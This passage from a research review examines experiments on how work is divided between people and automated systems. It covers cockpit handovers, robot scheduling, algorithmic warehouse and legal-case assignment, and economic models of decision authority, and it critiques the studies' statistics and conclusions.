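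The effect sizes also call for caution. The Lingnan University study compares the fatigue of the two forms as separate groups, which would mean about 34 people in each. With groups of that size, a comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. It could miss smaller differences, and those that reach significance will tend to be overestimated.

The results from Ge and colleagues support letting the system start a takeover when work piles up and letting the person decide when to take the task back. This is a narrower conclusion than Lingnan University's, which presents the study as a reason for people to keep control over task allocation. Ge and colleagues call for allocation that adapts to the context, but they did not test this combination. One weakness would be that a person in a quiet period may leave the task with the software for too long.

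People using the shared form reported considerably more fatigue in the later part of the experiment. This is more surprising than the performance result, because automation that takes over work should save people effort. Jie Xu, who led the research, attributes the fatigue to the effort of watching the system, working out why it acts and predicting what it will do next. Under the human-led form, people already know when the next change will come.

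### Accepting a handover or having it imposed

The Army experiment by Vogl and colleagues instead compared IntelSys-Advises with IntelSys-Decides. Its "voluntary" handovers happened only when the aviator agreed to a prompt, whereas in Ge and colleagues' human-led form the person started the handover. In the forced sessions, the aviator could neither start nor reverse a handover.

Vogl and colleagues combined about ten measures each of workload, situation awareness and trust into overall scores. They report effect sizes as η² (eta squared), which here is the share of the variation in a score, from 0 to 1, associated with the type of handover after removing consistent differences between aviators. The type of handover had a large effect on situation awareness (η² = 0.58) and trust (0.34), both in favour of voluntary handovers, but no clear effect on workload (0.07).

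The table gives the separate measures behind these effects, averaged over the two kinds of display. The *p* values allow for the number of comparisons, and a value below 0.05 means that chance is an unlikely explanation.

| Measure | Forced | Voluntary | η² | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio score, out of 100 | 44.3 | 69.2 | 0.65 | below 0.001 |
| Fuel score | 77.6 | 80.9 | 0.20 | 0.108 |
| Warning-light score | 65.7 | 66.9 | 0.04 | 0.479 |
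| Joystick score | 79.2 | 79.8 | 0.04 | 0.479 |
| Understanding of the situation, 0 to 1 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.63 | below 0.001 |
| Perception of the current state, 0 to 1 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.020 |
| Prediction of what comes next, 0 to 1 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.760 |
| Share of gaze on the fuel task while automated | 25.6% | 13.0% | 0.28 | 0.049 |
| Workload questionnaire, out of 100 | 61.6 | 60.8 | 0.02 | 0.490 |

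The radio task accounts for most of the difference in performance, possibly because interruptions disrupt it most. The aviator hears a three-part instruction and has a short time to enter it, so a change of control halfway through can spoil the whole response. If a circle drifts for a second while control of the joystick changes, performance drops much less.

Alternatively, aviators with a choice may have handed over the radio more often. The software's target score on that task was 80, far above the 44 the team scored in the forced sessions. Aviators used automation for about 12% of the time when handovers were voluntary and 10% when they were forced, but they may have used it for different tasks. In that case, the gain came from better allocation decisions rather than smoother handovers. Scoring each task during the ten seconds after every handover would help separate these explanations.

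The advantage in situation awareness was also narrower than the overall effect suggests. The researchers measured awareness by freezing the simulation without warning and asking questions. Voluntary handovers improved understanding, but forced handovers were associated with better perception of the current state, such as which lights were on. Neither improved prediction. One of the questions about understanding was which tasks had been automated during the previous round, and an aviator who has moved the switches himself remembers that more easily. Knowing who is doing what matters a great deal for safety, but part of the advantage may be memory of one's own actions, which would not help an aviator diagnose a failing pump.

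The evidence on trust came mainly from eye movements. Vogl and colleagues counted time spent looking at an automated task as a sign of distrust. In the forced sessions, aviators spent about a quarter of their gaze on the fuel task while the software was handling it, twice the share in the voluntary sessions, but they did not rate the automation's performance significantly lower. Aviators who might have to take back the pumps at any moment have good reason to watch the tanks, even if they trust the software. Much of what the researchers call distrust may therefore be preparation for the next handover, the same effort that Xu blames for fatigue.

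Asking for consent did not measurably increase the load, which agrees with Clamann's result and is further evidence against Rouse's objection to advice. But judging a suggestion in this simulation meant looking at a coloured switch, and a proposal that needs more thought could still be a burden.

Vogl and colleagues recommend handing over control only with the pilot's consent, except in emergencies such as an imminent collision. Even then, they want the system to justify the change clearly and let the pilot take control back quickly. Their results support consent over imposition in routine multitasking, but no session tested whether aviators would have done better still by starting changes themselves, without prompts.

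### Whether the system should explain itself

Xu seems to disagree with Vogl and colleagues about transparency, or how much a system shows of its state, reasons and intentions. Xu wants intelligent systems to explain why control is shifting. Vogl and colleagues conclude that a transparent display raised workload (η² = 0.35) and recommend showing less information during demanding flights.

Only the Army team tested the idea. Ge and colleagues compared two ways of allocating work but not different displays, so their recommendation is a reasonable inference from an explanation of why people struggled with the shared form.

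The Army finding has a more serious problem, because the averages that Vogl and colleagues report run against their conclusion.

| Measure | Switches only | Switches and extra panel | η² | Better with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.92 | The panel |
| Warning-light score, out of 100 | 65.2 | 67.5 | 0.46 | The panel |
| Prediction of what comes next, 0 to 1 | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.62 | The panel |
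| Understanding of the situation, 0 to 1 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.35 | Switches only |
| Workload questionnaire, out of 100 | 61.4 | 61.0 | 0.00 | No clear difference |
| Workload rating during flight, 1 to 10 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 0.03 | No clear difference |

The panel made a significant difference on only two individual workload measures, multitasking efficiency and the warning lights. It improved both by Vogl and colleagues' own averages, although they write that it worsened them. The averages also show that aviators predicted events much better with the panel, while the paper reports the opposite. Only the scores for understanding match the paper's account. Most of the aviators' own ratings of effort barely changed.

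The confusion may have arisen when the researchers turned performance scores into measures of workload. They reversed the signs so that a lower efficiency would count as a higher workload, and an efficiency of 0.63 became −0.63, which makes it easy to lose track of the direction. They then used a statistical method called principal components analysis to reduce ten measures to seven components. The direction of each component is arbitrary, so a high value can mean either more or less workload, and somebody has to check it against the original measures to find out. The conclusion may instead be right and the columns of averages mislabeled, and the published figures are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

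The panel clearly affected the workload measures, because a statistical model could identify which display an aviator had been using from those measures alone in about 97% of sessions. This result does not show which display is better.

The practical difference may be small. The strongest result concerns the multitasking measure, which the laboratory was still validating in 2024, according to Vogl, McCurry and colleagues' description of the software, *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery* (2024). The average warning-light scores differ by only 2.3 points, although the result looks large at 0.46. The score partly reflects how much of the five-second limit an aviator used. If the entire difference came from response time, it would amount to about a tenth of a second.

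Even if the panel did raise workload, it differs from what Xu has in mind. It stayed on the screen throughout the session, and reading its graph and changing its settings both take time, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of information from that of extra controls. A short message such as "Fuel is yours again, pump 3 has failed" would help an aviator notice the change and rebuild awareness, the two steps before resuming control. A workload graph helps an aviator anticipate a handover but does not show the state of the pumps. Vogl and colleagues favour explanations on demand and clear reasons for forced handovers, so their advice is closer to Xu's than it first appears.

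Ge and colleagues tested university students, while the Army aviators averaged about 2,600 flight hours. Experienced pilots might need less explanation or read a busy display more easily. *The Effect of Flight Expertise and Automation Reliability on Task Performance* (2026) compares experts with novices because earlier work suggested that expertise affects how people work with automation. But nobody tested how transparency affected the students, so differences between the participants cannot explain why it would help one group and hurt the other.

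The measures are the most likely source of the disagreement. The combined score is weak evidence that the panel raised workload, because its direction is uncertain and the aviators reported no extra effort. Neither experiment shows that explaining the purpose of a handover to the person receiving it helps, and neither gives a good reason to hide it.

The averages also cast doubt on the claim that voluntary handovers without the panel gave the best results. Across the four tasks, aviators with voluntary handovers averaged 75.7 with the panel and 72.7 without it, though most of that gap again comes from the radio. When handovers were forced, they averaged 66.3 with the panel and 67.0 without it. Whether handovers were voluntary almost certainly mattered more to performance than the panel did.

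### Rare failures, long shifts and lost skills

In the Army experiment, the software's reliability stayed at its target throughout, so aviators saw small mistakes all the time but no breakdown. Frequent small mistakes are easier to manage than a sudden failure after months of perfect operation. The 24 aviators flew for 40 minutes each, or 16 hours in total, so a fault that occurs once in 1,000 hours would have had less than a 2% chance of appearing. Researchers can stage a failure, as Endsley and Kiris did with their expert system, but people who encounter one within an hour of starting work may be more alert than a crew that has never seen one.

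A design can therefore look safe because its handovers are frequent and predictable, yet leave people unprepared for a rare, unpredictable one. Ge and colleagues come a little closer to this problem because the workload in their study changed sharply during the session, but a change in workload isn't a failure. After a failure, the person has to take over when the software's information may be wrong, so the display that normally helps them rebuild awareness may mislead them.

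Long duty periods add the risks of fatigue and lost vigilance. The aviators worked in ten-minute sessions, had slept for more than seven and a half hours on average the night before, and described themselves as alert. That may be why forced handovers left their workload ratings unchanged, while Ge and colleagues' participants grew more tired as their experiment went on. The measures also differ, since people can find each minute manageable and still tire over an afternoon. *Enhancing Pilot-Autopilot Collaboration in Cruising Operations Through Task Allocation* addresses the opposite danger, that pilots who only supervise a long cruise lose vigilance. It compares fully automated flight, flight with automatic thrust off, and manual flight, using 24 cadet pilots in an A320 simulator. A system that assigns work over a whole shift would have to prevent both fatigue and lost vigilance, so it would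 need to manage the hours between workload peaks as well as the peaks themselves.

Vogl and colleagues warn that pilots who rely heavily on automation may lose skills for lack of practice, and Endsley and Kiris list lost skills among the suspected causes of the out-of-the-loop problem. Skills fade over months, more slowly than awareness, so an experiment that lasts an hour or two can detect lost awareness but not lost skill.

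The rule for assigning work may matter as much for pilots' skills as the amount of automation. If software takes over the fuel task whenever workload passes a limit, the pilot practises it only when little else is going on. He may spend half his hours on the pumps and never handle a pump failure during a radio call. A person who delegates whenever he feels busy would lose the same practice, so this problem is not unique to IntelSys-Decides. Either arrangement could set aside some hard periods for manual work. The 1996 experiment suggests that this could help, because temporary manual monitoring made people better at noticing later failures. It would mean accepting worse performance in those periods in exchange for a more capable pilot later. To find out whether that is worthwhile, researchers would have to assign crews to different arrangements for months and test them regularly with the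 automation switched off.

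## How people work when a system assigns their tasks

Skills fade over months, but people can react to a system's authority on the first day. They may work harder if they consider the system fair, or put in less effort if nobody wants their judgment. The image study by Fügener and colleagues could not detect either reaction, because nobody in it received work from the AI.

How large a reaction would cancel the benefit of better assignments depends on how much of the work the person does:

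Fall in the person's accuracy that cancels the gain = extra right answers ÷ tasks the person does

Suppose a system's assignments add eight right answers per 100 tasks, and the person does 40 of those tasks. The gain disappears if the person's accuracy on those 40 falls by 20 percentage points. If the assignments add only two right answers, a fall of five points cancels the gain.

### A robot that schedules the team

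In *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues had 24 people each build a Lego model with a robot and a human assistant, played by one of the researchers. The model came in eight kits. Fetching and inspecting a kit was one job and building it was another, so there were 16 jobs. The robot could only fetch, while the two people could do both jobs. The three workers shared two fetching stations and had to finish each kit within ten minutes of starting to fetch it.

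Every participant worked under three conditions, in varying order. In the manual condition, the participant assigned all 16 jobs, as under Human-Decides. In the autonomous condition, the robot assigned them, as under IntelSys-Decides. In the semi-autonomous condition, participants chose their own jobs and the robot divided the rest. This split the authority to assign jobs between the participant and the robot but added no advice, so the experiment did not test IntelSys-Advises. The robot decided the order of the jobs in all three conditions.

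| Who assigned the jobs | Scheduling time | Assembly time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | 315 seconds | 582 seconds | 897 seconds |
| Participant and robot | 108 seconds | 564 seconds | 672 seconds |
| Robot | 30 seconds | 520 seconds | 550 seconds |

The team finished 347 seconds sooner when the robot assigned everything, but 285 of those seconds came from faster planning. The better plan saved the other 62 seconds, or about 11% of the assembly time. A factory that used one plan for ten identical products would save about 90 seconds on each. Participants also planned the whole team's work only once, so they might have become faster with practice.

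The robot planned better largely because of how the experiment was set up. It used Tercio, a scheduling program that finds near-optimal plans, and it had all the rules and the measured or expected time for every worker on every job. Participants had the same times but had to work out the schedule on paper. Conditions didn't change unexpectedly and no parts went missing, so participants had little chance to use knowledge that the program lacked. Gombolay and colleagues cite a study of aircraft-carrier decks in which experienced operators' rules of thumb beat an optimisation program.

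Participants were most willing to work with the robot again if it assigned all the jobs (*p* < 0.001 against either alternative), although the researchers had expected them to like partial control best. Nobody had told participants their times, so they must have been judging how smoothly the work went and how much trouble the planning was. One called planning for three workers a headache. A few disagreed, including one who wrote, "There is something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers." Others wanted the robot to assign the jobs but let people override it.

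The participants were students and young professionals who spent 90 minutes with a robot that posed no threat to their jobs. Many of the questions were about the robot and the team's performance, not about whether participants felt in control. People who are happy to let a robot plan 15 minutes of building with Lego may resent it after a year on a production line.

When participants chose their own jobs, they gave themselves about 12% more work than the robot gave them. After the experiment, Gombolay and colleagues also noticed weak statistical evidence that people who chose only their own jobs picked work that depended less on their teammates. That could have made the remaining work harder to schedule.

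In a second experiment, another 24 people worked with a human in the robot's place. The human pretended to plan with pen and paper while a researcher ran Tercio. Participants felt more liked, appreciated and understood by this partner than those in the first experiment had felt by the robot. Those who chose their own jobs took about 11% less work than Tercio would have given them, whereas those working with the robot had taken 12% more. Gombolay and colleagues suggest that people underestimate how long their own work takes, and do so more when working with a robot. But participants could see everyone's times, so those who took more work may have been reluctant to rely on the robot.

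Participants' willingness to work with the human partner again did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Giving the robot authority increased their willingness to work with it again much more than giving the human authority did. Relief at not having to plan therefore does not fully explain the robot result, since it would have made participants want the human to plan too.

### People who would rather decide

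Tausch, Peifer and colleagues (2022), in *Human–robot interaction*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from a laboratory experiment in which 87 people made goods with a robot. In the three conditions, a support system assigned the tasks, the participant could revise the system's assignments, or the participant assigned the tasks alone. The revisable version is close to IntelSys-Advises, so this is one of the few experiments to approximate all three arrangements.

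People reported more autonomy and control over the process when they assigned the tasks themselves, but also more mental effort. They seemed least satisfied with the process when they had no influence on it. When the system took part, their satisfaction depended on how much they trusted the system. These measures cover people's experience of the work, not their output, so they cannot show which arrangement made the better team.

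Two of the same researchers had earlier run an online experiment in which 151 people imagined making lollipops with a robot in an eight-step process. The researchers told some participants that the robot had assigned the steps and told others that management had. Both groups got the same division, with four steps for the person and four for the robot. The remaining participants divided the steps themselves, except for one step that the robot could not do.

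People who decided for themselves reported more autonomy and more *task identity*, the sense of doing a whole piece of work with a distinct result. They were also more satisfied with how the decision was made, the division of work and the day's output. Who made the decision accounted for 18% of the variation in satisfaction with the process. Whether the robot or management decided for them made no significant difference, but about 40% of the robot group thought the company had decided, so this was a poor test of how people feel about robots.

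The lollipop production was hypothetical. Every participant read that the day's output was 10,000, with no other figure for comparison, and those who had divided the work were more satisfied with that number. Having authority can therefore make people think better of a result without improving it. Those participants may also have been satisfied with the division of work partly because they had less to do, since they kept about three and a half steps on average, while participants in the other groups had four.

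Actual workers gave similar answers in a project described by EAPRIL, a European association for practice-based research on learning. The 25 workers learned to share tasks with a collaborative robot at their workplace. They liked deciding how to divide the tasks, and felt more competent and more in control when they could.

Part of the disagreement with Gombolay and colleagues may come from how hard the planning was. Dividing seven simple steps with no deadline is quick, while fitting 16 jobs around two stations and three workers took people about five minutes. People may like planning the work when it is easy but be glad to hand the planning over when it becomes a chore. The researchers also asked different questions. A person can reasonably feel less autonomous under a robot's plan and still want to use that plan again because the team works better.

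### The same work from a person or a machine

In both robot experiments that involved real work, changing who assigned the tasks could also change which tasks people got. A warehouse experiment separated these effects. In *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*, Bai, Dai and colleagues (2022) spent 15 days studying workers who collected goods for customers of Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. Half of the workers got their lists of goods from a machine, apparently chosen by an algorithm. The other half got them from a person who, according to Washington University's Olin Blog, secretly followed the same algorithm.

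Workers who were assigned tasks by a machine rated the assignment about one standard deviation fairer than workers who were assigned tasks by a person, and they collected goods 15.6% to 17.9% more efficiently. The gain lasted beyond the first day, and a second experiment with different workers had similar results. Both groups got their lists by the same rule, so better allocation cannot explain the difference.

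Bai and colleagues attribute the productivity gain to fairness. UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap* reports that the workers most sensitive to fairness gained the most. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) describes mixed findings on AI managers, but links them to higher productivity among workers who value consistency, particularly those who expect a human manager to be biased. A similar gain might therefore appear in a warehouse where workers suspect favouritism.

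The experiment had only 50 workers, so the true effect could be much smaller. Scanning a code also differs from taking a list from a person in ways other than fairness. For example, a worker might spend less time talking. Neither group could take a list from a pile on a table, which UCLA Anderson Review gives as the usual practice there. The results favour an apparent algorithm over an apparent human boss, but they do not show how either compares with letting workers take lists themselves.

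The gain also depends on workers believing that the algorithm is fairer. According to Delve's *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms*, it did not matter whether it really was. A system that was no fairer could therefore earn extra effort, but lose it once workers noticed that the heavy lists kept going to the same people.

Assigning cases by algorithm led to worse results at Peru's national environmental enforcement agency. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) studied 95 legal analysts there, who handled 1,405 cases against companies. Managers continued to assign cases to some analysts, while an algorithm assigned them to the others. The algorithm used each case's complexity, its deadlines and the expected time for each stage, and it spread the work more evenly.

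When managers assigned the work, analysts finished about 40% of their cases on time. The figure was about 5 percentage points lower when the algorithm assigned it, so roughly one in eight of the cases that would have been on time was late. Fines and appeals did not differ detectably, so analysts do not seem to have worked faster under managers by doing worse legal work.

Ferreira and Cermeño León attribute the loss to how cases were matched to analysts. Managers gave complex cases to experienced analysts, using what they knew about each person's writing, knowledge of the industry and reliability under pressure, none of which was in the agency's data. The agency also ran the algorithm in June 2023, before it had hired 34 of the 104 analysts it was planning for, so 34 of the lists were made before anyone knew who would get them. An algorithm with data on the analysts' past results might have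 done much better.

The agency also used the software to suggest completion dates to analysts for a random selection of cases. Analysts could ignore the dates, but the suggestions raised on-time completion by about 4 percentage points, mostly among cases that managers had assigned. Ferreira and Cermeño León point out that an algorithm might also have done better than the one they tested if managers could override its recommendations.

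The two field results are compatible. In the warehouse, the lists of about 20 items were much alike and the experiment held the assignment rule constant, so only the workers' reaction could change output. In Peru, legal cases and analysts varied a great deal, and any gain from a fairer-looking process was too small to offset the harm from poor matching. Both experiments concern work divided among people. When a system divides work between people and itself, workers might suspect it of keeping the best jobs, but neither experiment tested this.

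### Authority as a reason to make an effort

The Peruvian managers already knew their analysts from working with them every day. In other jobs, people have to make an effort to find out which decision is right, and they may not bother if someone else will decide. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, analyse this problem for an employer who can give authority to a person or an AI. The AI's choices are closer to what the employer wants, but a person without authority may have less reason to learn what each choice would bring. Their argument covers decisions in general, and it applies to assigning tasks when the person can learn something useful about who should do what.

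In an invented example, a clinic divides 100 scans between a doctor and a program. Only the doctor can check the patients' notes, which help to show who would read each scan better. Whoever then assigns the scans can use what she finds. The doctor likes to keep a few interesting scans that the program would read better, so the program assigns scans better than she does when both have the same information.

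| Scans read correctly | Doctor assigns | Program assigns |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor has checked the notes | 88 | 92 |
| Nobody has checked the notes | 76 | 80 |

Both rows show that the program assigns the scans better than the doctor when they have the same information. However, checking the notes takes effort, which the doctor counts as a loss of 6 points. Checking is worth 10 points to her if she assigns the scans, because she can act on what she learns, but only 3 if the program assigns them. She therefore checks the notes only when she has the authority, so the clinic gets 88 if she decides and 80 if the program does. It should let the doctor decide.

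More generally, let *E* be the number of right answers that the person's effort adds, and *A* the program's advantage when both have the same information. If the person makes the effort only when she has authority, she should have it when:

*E* > *A*

Here *E* is 12 and *A* is 4. The condition no longer matters if the clinic can get the notes checked another way, such as by paying for it, because the program can then assign the scans and reach 92. The condition fails if the program improves enough to beat the doctor's 88 without the notes, for example by scoring 90.

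Athey and colleagues also conclude that an employer who wants effort from workers may invest less in making the AI reliable. In the example, suppose the program cannot assign some share *u* of the scans and leaves them to the doctor. Before she knows which scans those will be, she has to decide whether to check the notes. Checking is then worth 10*u* + 3(1 − *u*) to her, which is more than 6 once *u* passes about 43%. With *u* at 45%, she checks, and the clinic gets about 90 scans right, more than if either had all the authority. If engineers improve the program so that it leaves her only 10% of the scans, she stops checking and the clinic gets just under 80 right.

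They find that such an employer may also adopt a biased AI. In the clinic, a program biased towards the doctor's own preferences would make her notes more valuable to her, and a small bias could do less harm than losing her effort.

How often people behave like this doctor is uncertain. Participants in the laboratory experiment by Tausch and colleagues reported more mental effort when they assigned the tasks, but the extra effort may have gone only into assigning them. In the kidney trial, clinicians who knew that advice was coming gave worse first answers than those who had no AI, possibly because they tried less hard. Warehouse workers put in more effort with no authority at all, but they used it to collect goods faster, not to learn something the algorithm did not know. The argument is strongest for jobs like the Peruvian managers', where the decision-maker's knowledge of people and cases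 matters. If the agency made the algorithm permanent, managers would have less reason to keep learning who was good at what, and a five-month experiment would miss most of the resulting loss of knowledge.

### When the system hands out the work

Economists call someone who delegates a task a principal and someone who carries it out an agent. Delegation can go wrong because the agent may want different things from the principal and usually knows more about the work. *Task delegation from AI to humans* (Guggenberger, 2023) applies this theory to AI systems that delegate to people, drawing on interviews and a review of earlier research. Some of the conflicts fit the existing theory, but the study also identifies causes of tension specific to AI-to-human delegation. Interviews can reveal problems that a short experiment misses, but they can't show how common those problems are or how much they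 reduce output.

A system that assigns tasks may not detect that a worker is tired, and she may do a task badly to get rid of it. A human supervisor faces the same problems but can ask her what is wrong. People may also tire of watching the system, as Ge and colleagues' participants seem to have done.

Delegation by confidence threshold could set workers' interests against their team's, because many of the cases the system sends to people are hard for them too. A radiologist who used to read a mixture of scans would spend the day on difficult ones. Her accuracy would probably fall even if she read each scan as well as before, and a hospital that judged her on that figure would be penalising her for taking the cases the system could not handle. She would have good reason to resist the arrangement even if it improved the hospital's results. To judge her fairly, the hospital would have to compare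 her with other radiologists on the same scans.
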